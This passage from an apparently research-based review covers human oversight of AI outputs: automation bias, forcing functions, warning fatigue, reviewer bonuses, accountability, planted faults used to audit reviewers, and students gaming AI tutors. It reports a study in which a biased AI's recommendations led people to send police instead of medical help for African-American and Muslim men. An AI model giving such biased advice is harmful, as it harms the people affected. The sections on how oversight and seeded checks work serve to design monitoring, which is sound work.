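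Changing how the AI words its advice may be easier than demanding more effort from reviewers. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. *AI Watchdog* cites a later study of similar emergencies, by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of a biased AI.

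### Interruptions that people stop noticing

Buçinca's meal task took about fifteen minutes, but a developer may see the same approval screen every day for years. People respond less and less to a recurring signal, which psychologists call habituation. Research on browser warnings and medical alerts is a better guide to this problem than the experiments with AI.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones for three weeks and increasingly ignored warnings about what the apps could access. Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in both experiments, and after three weeks people still heeded the varied warnings more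 than the unchanging ones.

Changing a warning's appearance makes people notice it, but they still have to read the right part. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) got people used to a dialog box containing a line that never mattered, then put crucial information in that line. People were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision if the dialog temporarily blocked the risky option and directed them to the line. This is some of the best evidence that a forcing step can remain effective despite repetition, although the repetition was all within a single experiment.

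Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, found that people disregarded security messages more when the messages interrupted another task than when they arrived just after it. A coding agent could therefore hold requests that aren't urgent until the developer finishes what she is typing.

Showing fewer warnings is probably better than redesigning them. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that their new browser warnings worked better than the existing ones, but far too many people still ignored them. The researchers recommended getting rid of warnings in harmless situations. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated alerts about the same patient. But responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, so the number of alerts may have mattered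 more than their familiarity. Clinicians may also have good reasons to override alerts for patients who set off many of them.

Suppose the developer has to review 10,000 requests, of which 20, or one in 500, are dangerous. An automatic filter clears 95% of the harmless requests but also lets two of the dangerous ones through. She now sees 517 requests, about one in 29 of which is dangerous, so she has far more reason to read each one and far more time to do it. But nobody looks at the two dangerous requests the filter let through, so it is an improvement only if she would have missed more than two without it.

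### What forced thinking costs

A 30-second wait on each of forty requests adds up to twenty minutes, which the reviewer may spend reading her email. She can evade the other designs at least as easily by typing any first answer, not pressing the advice button, or choosing the first assumption on the list. Ghosh and colleagues' participants answered questions about more steps than they had to, which suggests that they took the exercise seriously, but they could earn a bonus for good feedback. A developer who finds the questions tiresome can switch on automatic approval, as many users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* had done.

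In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a researcher named Riva similarly warns that people usually abandon consumer tools that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. Riva expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to be more patient. Even in these fields, forcing functions have made automation bias worse or added to physicians' alert fatigue, according to research cited in *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models.

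Forcing people to think first can also make them too attached to their own answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and writing an impression down could strengthen that tendency. Schlicker's physicians instead deferred to the AI too much. Whether answering first leads to too much deference or too little probably depends on how accurate people think the AI is.

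A hospital trial by Strom and colleagues (2010) shows that a very strong interruption can put patients at risk. Their software came close to blocking doctors from prescribing a particular antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors complied with about 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

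Buçinca and colleagues recommend saving the most effective forcing functions for the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That seems right, and it would also limit habituation. For example, a coding agent could list files without asking but require the developer to name what a command will delete before running it. The developer could still copy the name from the screen without thinking. None of these experiments with AI lasted long enough to show how soon people would start doing that.

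## Studies of pay, accountability and job design

A developer can satisfy a forcing step by copying a file name off the screen, without thinking about the command. Her employer can also try to give her a reason to think by changing her pay, her accountability or the design of her job. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But that kind of bonus pays the same whether someone works out the right answer or accepts it without checking.

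### A bonus for working it out

Holstein and colleagues propose a separate bonus, θ, which a person earns only by solving the task herself and getting it right. The other symbols mean the same as in the acceptance threshold (reward γ, penalty β, effort λ). With the bonus, the rule becomes:

accept when P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β).

An overseer who solves a task herself spends effort λ every time but collects the bonus θ only when she is right. She is right with probability P_H, so the bonus is worth θP_H to her on average. If θ = λ/P_H, the average bonus exactly offsets her effort, and she accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as she is.

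In the earlier example, the stakes γ + β are 10, the effort is 1 and she is right 85% of the time. Without a bonus, she accepts an AI that is right only 75% of the time. A bonus of 1/0.85, or about 1.18, raises her threshold to 85%. A bonus of 3 would raise it to just above 100%, so she would solve every task herself even if the AI never made a mistake.

The right bonus is hard to set because nobody can observe λ, and a worker who is asked about it has a reason to exaggerate. A colleague who finds the task equally tiring but is right only half the time would need a bonus of 2, so the employer would have to offer the less accurate worker more.

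### Three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, people saw the AI's answer and a rough confidence level. They could accept the answer or solve the task themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared and they picked from 16 categories. In earlier data, people had done better than the AI on ten of the photographs, worse on ten and about equally well on the rest.

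Sixty people worked under each scheme. With no bonus, every right answer earned 6p. With the flat bonus, a right answer earned 3p, plus another 3p if the person had chosen to solve the task. With the targeted bonus, a right answer also earned 3p, and solving the task added 6p, but only on the 15 photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed fee.

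| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI without trying the task | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses led people to follow the AI less. The targeted bonus also focused their effort where the researchers intended. People followed the AI on 10% of the photographs that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't.

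It is much less certain that the bonuses changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report every accuracy difference in the table as statistically significant, but their test seems to have treated the weight given to each person's results as extra people. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations overall, and by 0.25 where people beat the AI. In an ordinary test with 60 people in each group, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 60% and 17% of the time, respectively. On the photographs that carried the bonus, accuracy was 53.7%, barely above the 52.4% for people without a bonus on the same photographs.

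People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a higher mental workload, about 4.6 on a standard questionnaire against 4.2 without a bonus. Multiplying accuracy by photographs completed gives an estimate of about 15 correct answers in five minutes, one fewer than for people with no bonus. If the gain in accuracy is real, working more slowly would be worthwhile for someone reviewing dangerous commands, but not for someone sorting holiday pictures.

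### Collecting the bonus without the work

The flat bonus had an obvious loophole, because following a correct AI answer earned 3p, but choosing to solve the task and then entering the same answer earned 6p. When people chose to solve a photograph, they gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time under the flat bonus, 31.8% under the targeted one and 17.3% with no bonus. Some admitted they did this for the money.

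These percentages overstate the gaming, because someone who works honestly will often agree with the AI, especially on photographs where the AI is right, and people with the flat bonus took on many more of those photographs. Still, they followed the AI on only 30% of the photographs where it did better than people, compared with 73% for people with no bonus, and their accuracy on those photographs didn't fall. The simplest explanation is that many of them remembered the AI's answer and typed it in.

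The flat bonus may also have been too generous. Holstein and colleagues didn't set it at λ/P_H. They chose an amount that would make always following the AI and always solving the task pay the same, assuming that people needed 20 seconds to solve a photograph. In practice, people with the flat bonus completed nearly 27 in five minutes and chose to solve most of them. At that speed, someone who solved everything and was right half the time would earn about 81p, against 45p for someone who always followed the AI. (Copying answers must have accounted for some of the speed.)

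The targeted scheme pays no bonus for checking answers in which the AI is confident, so it works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Holstein and colleagues calibrated their AI's confidence before the experiment. If a coding agent were confident that a setup script was harmless, but the script deleted a database, the developer would earn no bonus for reading the script.

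Both schemes also need someone to find out which decisions were right. Holstein and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as suitable fields, because organisations there record individual decisions and often learn how they turned out. They expect more difficulty where workers have fixed salaries or results take years to appear. They also cite Ho and colleagues (2015), who found that performance pay raised quality only on tasks where extra effort leads to better work. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may not have had such a task, since they spent more time on applications without becoming clearly more accurate.

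### Accountable for what

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their conduct to someone else. Holding them accountable costs an employer less than a bonus, but the effect seems to depend on which part of the job they expect to justify.

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct.

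The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students who had never had the aid missed only 0.2. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students obeyed it 3.9 times on average. Too much faith in the aid can't be the whole explanation, because they estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. (They still handled more events correctly overall than students without the aid.)

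Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and obeyed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or for following the target did not help in the same way. This makes sense, since people who expect to justify their speed have a reason to skip the gauges.

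Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already have a sense of responsibility that students lack, so an experimenter's instructions would add little. However, the researchers noticed the pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

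A smaller experiment gives accountability some further support. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 people, so the result could easily change in a larger study.

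Accountability can also make decisions worse. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) cites research in which people made poorer choices because they tried to anticipate what the person they answered to would prefer. A developer whose manager complains about every delay, but seldom hears about a bad approval, would learn to approve quickly. An employer could counter this by asking her to explain a random sample of her approvals and refusals before anybody knows how they turned out. She would then have to justify how she decided instead of guessing what her manager wanted to hear.

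### Interest in the work

Some reviewers read carefully because they find the work interesting or satisfying, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. Suqing Wu and others (2025), cited by Holstein and colleagues, found that working with generative AI often improved people's performance but reduced their intrinsic motivation. If the same happens to reviewers, they will need more outside encouragement while the AI also gives them less to do.

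Paying overseers might make them even less motivated, because a reward can replace a person's own interest in a task, an effect called crowding out. In a review of 128 experiments, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) found that people who expected a reward for a task they enjoyed were less inclined to do it afterwards for its own sake. This did not happen with dull tasks, where people had little interest to lose.

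Approving routine requests is closer to dull work, so there is probably little risk that pay will crowd out interest in the task. The risk matters more for a programmer who likes hunting for bugs and might stop doing it when there is no bonus. Liang and colleagues (2018), whom Holstein and colleagues also cite, found that the effect of money on effort depended on how interested workers already were in the task.

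Neither finding comes from people reviewing AI outputs, and Holstein and colleagues did not measure job satisfaction in their experiment, which took people about 12 minutes. Crowding out would show up in what reviewers did after the bonus ended. Until someone tests this, an employer has more reason to worry that people will game a bonus than that the bonus will make them enjoy the work less.

### Faults that the employer plants

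Most employers can't reward accuracy directly, because they seldom learn which approvals were mistakes. They can instead reward overseers for catching seeded checks, which are known faults mixed into the real work.

Airport security calls this method threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener must decide whether to stop the bag. The software then displays a message that the threat she caught was artificial, or that she missed one. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, so the artificial ones give her practice and show her employer whether she would notice. They also make threats less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect.

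Companies that pay people to label data similarly use items whose correct labels they already know. De Alfaro and colleagues cite evidence that such items improve workers' performance, but describe two drawbacks. The company pays for labels it already has, and workers can identify the test items by comparing what they received, since an item that everybody received is probably a test. In a class where students grade each other's projects, students would recognize the test if they were all given the same memorable project. One remedy the researchers describe is to insert common errors into items on which reliable workers agree, which gives a larger and more varied supply of test items.

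Comparing reviewers with each other would be cheaper than planting faults, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that under some systems of mutual checking, workers lose less if they all give the same answer to everything than if they do the work. Reviewers who approve every request agree perfectly, so a colleague who reads one and blocks it appears to be wrong. Planted faults avoid this problem because the employer already knows the right answer.

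### How much 100 seeded checks can tell

Suppose a company plants 100 dangerous commands among a reviewer's requests and she blocks 14. Her estimated catch rate is 14%. If each command had the same chance of being caught, independently of the others, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

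Her true catch rate is therefore probably between about 7% and 21%. That range is narrow enough to show that she misses most dangerous commands, but too wide to rank her against her colleagues. If another reviewer blocked 22 out of 100, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of 5.4 points and could easily be due to chance. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many planted commands.

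Even 100 planted commands take a long time to accumulate. If the company plants one in every 200 requests and an overseer handles 100 requests a day, she will need 200 working days to see 100 of them. A team of twenty would together need ten days, so planted commands are much more practical for measuring a team or comparing two screen designs than for judging one person.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of fault the company planted. If the planted commands are cruder than real ones, it will overstate the reviewer's performance. The company would also have to check a sample of her refusals, in case she blocks good requests.

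### A stronger motive to read

Planted faults also increase what a reviewer gains from reading. In the audit model, a reviewer who reads catches 60% of faults, and each miss that the employer traces to her costs her $100. The employer traces only 20% of real misses but every miss of a planted fault, so even a few planted faults have a large effect. The table leaves the model's other figures unchanged.

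| Share of planted requests | Expected gain from reading one explanation | Longest reading time that is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.06 | 5 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.12 | 11 seconds |
| 1 in 200 | $0.36 | 32 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | $0.66 | 59 seconds |

Even if the AI's error rate fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, planting faults in one in 200 requests would still make it worthwhile to read for about 28 seconds.

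But a $100 penalty for each planted fault missed would be harsh on a reviewer who does her job properly. In a week with 1,000 requests and five planted faults, a reviewer who read everything would catch three on average and lose $200 for the other two. One who read nothing would lose $500. The employer could create the same $300 difference by paying $100 for each planted fault caught. The careful reviewer would then earn $300 and the careless one nothing, but the employer would bear the cost.

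Planting one fault per 200 requests adds only 0.5% to the reviewer's reading time. Making the faults realistic takes longer, and the software has to ensure that a planted command never runs, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers also see more faults than the AI really produces, so they may start to reject good outputs. In the experiments on rare targets, bursts of frequent targets raised both detections and false alarms. Reviewers who know about the tests may also assume that a real request is a test when it looks alarming.

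The greatest harm from planted errors may be to the relationship between reviewers and their employer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes planted errors as one of several ways to find out whether oversight is working, and warns that all of them are a form of workplace surveillance, whose data an employer could later use to judge performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to score well on it. A reviewer who learns to recognise the style of planted commands could score perfectly without reading any of the others.

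Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Reviewers would probably accept this more readily than a fine, but it would remove most of the financial motive shown in the table. An employer therefore has to decide whether to use planted errors mainly to find tired reviewers or to financially reward attentive ones.

### What graders wanted from the job

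*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which people tried an oversight job and then redesigned it. The twelve participants, from psychology and computer science, had all graded student work before. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers.

Most participants began by grading every answer again and comparing the results with the AI's marks. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, which was too little time to finish the job properly, and they found this frustrating. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One participant looked for answers to which the AI had given too many points and felt guilty about taking points away. Another concentrated on students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group.

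Their paper prototypes reflected these experiences. Every group added ways to sort or filter the answers, such as putting borderline fails first or starting with those where the AI was least confident, which one participant described as "where they need me most". Several wanted to see how their corrections changed the final results. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers with other graders, and others included reminders to take breaks or stop after a set time.

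*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* interprets these ideas through SMART, a model from organisational psychology. According to SMART, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The paper derives twelve design considerations, including the variety of skills the job uses, the reviewer's understanding of her role, and feedback on the effects of her decisions.

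These graders tried to check too much, which is almost the opposite of the problem with the developer who approves requests unread. Two groups removed the "accept" button for individual answers so that graders wouldn't feel obliged to judge each one. That might help a conscientious grader who has 82 answers and 20 minutes, but it would let an unmotivated reviewer approve answers without even pressing a button.

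People also catch different errors depending on what they find meaningful. The participant who looked for students who had been failed unfairly said that getting too many points does a student no harm. A team of such graders would correct the AI's overly harsh marks but overlook students who had passed by mistake. An employer who wants both kinds of error caught can't just let reviewers choose the cases they care about.

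### Breaks, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens people's ability to oversee it, because people who only approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work and lose track of what the agent is doing. They recommend that employers redesign the job by scheduling breaks, moving people between tasks, sharing long or high-stakes reviews among several people, and having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

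Mitchell and colleagues also want to replace output targets that discourage scrutiny with rewards for good oversight, and to have work reviewed by people who don't benefit from it. The developer in the opening example wants her program repaired, so every refusal delays her own work. A reviewer with no stake in the program would have less reason to approve the setup script without scrutiny, but would also know less about what it should do.

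Their paper is a position paper and doesn't test any of these measures. Other research supports some of them, but the participants were usually watching for signals or writing short programs, not reviewing AI outputs all day.

| Change to the job | Related evidence | Tested with people who review AI outputs all day? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular breaks | A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in detection during long watches | No |
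| Rotation between tasks | Short interruptions and a telephone call helped people on long watches, but neither is the same as a new task | No |
| Shorter queues | Clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the number rose | No |
| More varied cases | Graders said they were more interested in unusual answers | No |
| Feedback on results | It helped people on long watches, and programmers fixed more defects after seeing how they had done | No |
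| No "accept" button for individual items | Two workshop groups chose it | No |
| Reviewers with no stake in the output | None in these studies | No |

Feedback and breaks have the best support. Feedback is also easier to combine with seeded checks, because reviewers can learn immediately whether they caught a planted fault, whereas the consequences of a real one may take months to appear. The programmers may have improved partly through practice, so feedback alone might help less.

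Shortening a queue means choosing which answers to leave out. In 20 minutes, a grader can check 82 answers for less than 15 seconds each or 20 answers for a minute each. Checking fewer is better only if she or the software can identify the 20 most likely to be wrong. Like the targeted bonus, this approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is mistaken.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to notice when a reviewer is losing focus. One existing idea is to watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Time is a doubtful guide, though, since people whose minds had wandered in the letter-search experiment sometimes took slightly longer. Mitchell and colleagues add two untested ideas. An employer could track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, or whether an agent's writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its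 reviewer tires.

### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that employers don't need to redesign jobs because the problem is temporary. On this view, people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge results from search engines.

Agents are harder to follow than search engines because people must authorise actions as a plan unfolds, rather than just evaluate results. People already report that they struggle to stay attentive, and one study found weaker connections between brain areas in people who wrote essays with a language model. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to catch up, and some improvements make errors harder to spot.

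The evidence for the second reply is weak. Some of the reports are blog and forum posts, and writing an essay is different from checking an agent's work. Neither kind of evidence shows that people can't learn to do better. Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, even among experts, which is a stronger reason for doubt.

People may also adapt by paying less attention. Computer users learned to ignore security warnings, and a reviewer whose AI is nearly always right may learn to stop reading, which fits her incentives but not her employer's needs. An employer could tell whether reviewers are adapting well or badly by planting the same share of faults in a team's work for a year and tracking whether the catch rate rises or falls.

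## Studies of students who skip help in tutoring software

Most experiments on overseers last an hour or less, but researchers have spent decades studying students who skip explanations. Tutoring programs offer step-by-step help to students who often want only the answer. The programs log every click, so researchers can see who spent time on the help and who skipped it, then test how much each student learned.

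A typical program gives hints in a fixed order, from vague to specific. Suppose a student has to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The first hint might be a question about the slopes of parallel lines. If she clicks again, the program gives her the slope, 2/3, and another click shows her how to write a line's equation from its slope and one point. The last hint, which researchers call the bottom-out hint, is the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. Designers put the vague hints first so that students will work out as much as they can themselves.

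Many students are willing to read only the hint that lets them finish. They click through the earlier hints too fast to read them. When they reach the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, they typically study it for some time and then follow it, according to *Clicking through hints* from LearnLab, an American research centre on learning.

Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger described this habit in a 2000 paper on whether students know when they need help. Aleven and colleagues later found that 30% of students' actions were rapid requests for one hint after another, according to LearnLab's *The Help Tutor*. They also judged 72% of students' actions in a geometry program to be poor uses of help. That figure includes times when students needed help but didn't ask for it, and it depends on the researchers' standard for when students should ask.

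Students who go straight to the answer can still learn from it. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* that some students use the last hint, which gives the answer, as a worked example and figure out for themselves why it is right. Their model used logged response times to separate good uses of the answer from bad ones, and it predicted how much students learned.

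### Gaming the system

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues use the term "gaming the system" for exploiting a program's help and feedback to get right answers without thinking about the material. Two forms are clicking through hints and guessing systematically, such as by entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 until the program accepts one. These aren't quite cheating, because they don't break any rules.

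Baker and colleagues observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during two lessons on drawing scatterplots. Each observer watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed before the lesson, while appearing to look at somebody else. In 563 observations, students were gaming 3% of the time and chatting about other things 11% of the time. The observers saw 24% of the students gaming at least once.

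Students who gamed the software more did worse on a test after the lessons. The correlation was −0.38, about as strong as the one between their scores before and after the lessons (0.32). Chatting had a weaker correlation with test scores (−0.19), which could be due to chance, and staring into space had almost none. The way students avoided the work seems to have mattered more than the time they spent avoiding it.

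The students who gamed most also knew the least at the start. Eight frequent gamers averaged 8% on the first test and 44% on the second. Another 24 students started about as low, at 7%, but were never seen gaming, and they averaged 68% on the second test. With so few frequent gamers, even that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Three per cent of the 563 observations is about 17, and the observers saw 17 students gaming, so they must have caught most of them only once. Whether a student counted as a frequent gamer could depend on 20 seconds of one lesson. Measurement this rough usually makes a real relationship harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so the overall correlation is more believable than the comparison with eight students. Baker's later account, *Gaming the System: A Retrospective Look*, explains that the researchers did not set out to study gaming. They tested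 several behaviours, which made a chance finding more likely, but later research supports the result. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* cites studies in which gaming predicted lower scores on state tests and lower college enrolment.

None of this shows how much gaming itself harms learning, because students may game on the steps they find hardest and might have learned little from those steps anyway.

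Classroom observers see few instances of gaming, but logs record every action. Researchers train a program to find patterns in the logs, such as bursts of quick errors, that match what observers saw. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues describe two obstacles: a new group of students may invent its own ways of gaming, and the same behaviour can look different in the logs of another lesson. An employer who built a detector of rubber-stamping from one team's records would face both. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that between 10% and 40% of students game at least some of the time in the systems studied.

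*Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that gaming has more to do with frustration than with general disengagement. In Baker and colleagues' study, frequent gamers spent 15% of their time on other distractions, almost the same as the 14% for students who never gamed, so boredom doesn't explain gaming very well. Gamers are busy and want to finish, much like the developer who approves a setup script without reading it.

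### Remedies and their effects

Some designers tried to make gaming harder by adding a delay before each new hint, and others by removing the bottom-out hint. When Baker and colleagues reviewed these changes in 2004, nobody had conclusively shown that they worked. The researchers warned that students could keep finding new shortcuts as designers blocked old ones, and that the changes could slow down the majority who use hints properly.

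More recent evidence on withholding answers is mixed. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed research on AI in education and found only 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a repository of 1,686. In one of them, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from an AI. Some got the answer and an explanation immediately, and others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer immediately scored higher on a later test. Those who got hints first reported more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often, which might mean they were persisting or guessing.

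There is better evidence for asking students to explain steps themselves, at least when the program checks their explanations. In 2002, Aleven and Koedinger reported that students using a geometry program understood the material better, and did better on unfamiliar problems, if they had to name the rule behind each step. But when Fütterer and colleagues added prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot, in an experiment with 241 German pupils, those who got the prompts didn't use better strategies, try harder or learn more than pupils using the ordinary chatbot. The prompts also made the subject seem less relevant to them. A likely reason is that students can ignore advice to reflect, whereas the geometry program wouldn't accept a wrong rule.

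In 2006, Baker and colleagues tested two remedies together. An animated character called Scooter the Tutor looked displeased when the software detected gaming, and students got extra exercises on the material they had skipped. This kind of response halved the frequency of gaming, according to the Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System*. Students who received many of the extra exercises also learned considerably more than gamers usually do. Because the remedies were tested together, their effects can't be separated, but the exercises are the likelier cause of the learning. The exercises also removed the reward for gaming, because students could no longer finish sooner by skipping material.

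Requiring students to show mastery before they move on works on the same principle. When Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for American middle schools, students improved on the material they practised only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Scores on a later test showed no clear overall improvement. Baker and colleagues had already noticed that a patient student can still get through by gaming the software, because the program eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and because teachers move slow students forward so that they don't fall too far behind.

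Telling students why the work matters has done little. In Digital Promise's *How to Recognize and Address Gaming the System*, Baker recommends messages about the harm that gaming does, along with extra work and alerts to teachers. But when Fütterer and colleagues tested a chatbot that stressed the usefulness of the subject, it had no clear effect on pupils' interest, effort or knowledge. Teaching students how to use help has also been disappointing. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* reports that researchers who tried it did not achieve the effect they wanted under any conditions. They came to suspect that students who skip hints lack motivation more than knowledge.

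LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop* reports that students game the software more in lessons whose problems lack the text designers usually add to make them interesting. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that the barest approval screen will hold a reviewer's attention best.

### AI tutors with and without limits

Chatbots let students get the answer much faster than any sequence of hints did. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Each of the four 90-minute sessions consisted of a lesson, then practice problems, then an exam that students took without help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

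The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their books and notes. Others had an unrestricted tutor, a chat program built on GPT-4 that was given the problem and would usually give the answer if asked. The rest had a guarded tutor, also built on GPT-4, that was given the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from the teachers. It was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. The line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 comes from one of these sessions. The grades below combine the average for students without AI with the estimated effect of each tutor.

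| | Books and notes | Unrestricted tutor | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice grade | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam grade | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Students with the unrestricted tutor did better in practice but about a sixth worse in the exam. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice grades and left exam grades unchanged. But it both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions to work from, so the result doesn't show that withholding answers is enough. Cao and colleagues' students did better without answers being withheld.

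Students misjudged how the tutors affected them. Those with the unrestricted tutor did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Their confidence was as unreliable as that of the programmers who handed over code with silent defects.

This experiment is unusually relevant to oversight because the unrestricted tutor was often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right 51% of the time. It made reasoning errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%. The message students sent it most often was "What is the answer?", and they were in the same position as an overseer with an error-prone AI.

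In the statistical model, access to the tutor raised practice grades by about 36 percentage points on problems the tutor always got right, and lowered them by about 9 points (0.362 − 0.448 = −0.086) on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Students who spotted an error and fell back on their notes should have done about as well as they would have without the tutor, so the loss suggests that many wrote down the wrong answer. The estimate assumes that the effect of errors grows linearly with how often the tutor is wrong.

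Bastani and colleagues go further and argue that students were copying without reading. High school students know arithmetic fairly well, so those who read the answers should have caught arithmetic slips more often than errors of reasoning, but both kinds did similar damage. The test is clever, but the margin of error on the arithmetic figure is wide enough that those slips might have done only about 60% as much damage as errors of reasoning. The researchers conclude that students were either unable to detect the failures or unwilling to make the effort, and the experiments on overseers leave the same ambiguity.

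Students seem to take the same shortcut in ordinary homework. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose study Walker and colleagues include, used ten years of records from a mathematics platform to compare two kinds of problems. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot, while problems with an interactive graph are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, or about 11% a year. Students also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests.

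### Tutors that few students use

Many students don't use a tutor much when it won't simply give them the answer. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students who had access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years. Almost all (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is engagement.

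Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, likewise called the tutor "a non-event" for many students in *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, an interview with the education news site Chalkbeat. He compared it to someone sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which most won't do. He later wrote, in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, that he had meant the first version and that a redesigned one drives deeper engagement, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. A good test of that claim would be whether students now ask for help in more than 17% of sessions where they make a mistake.

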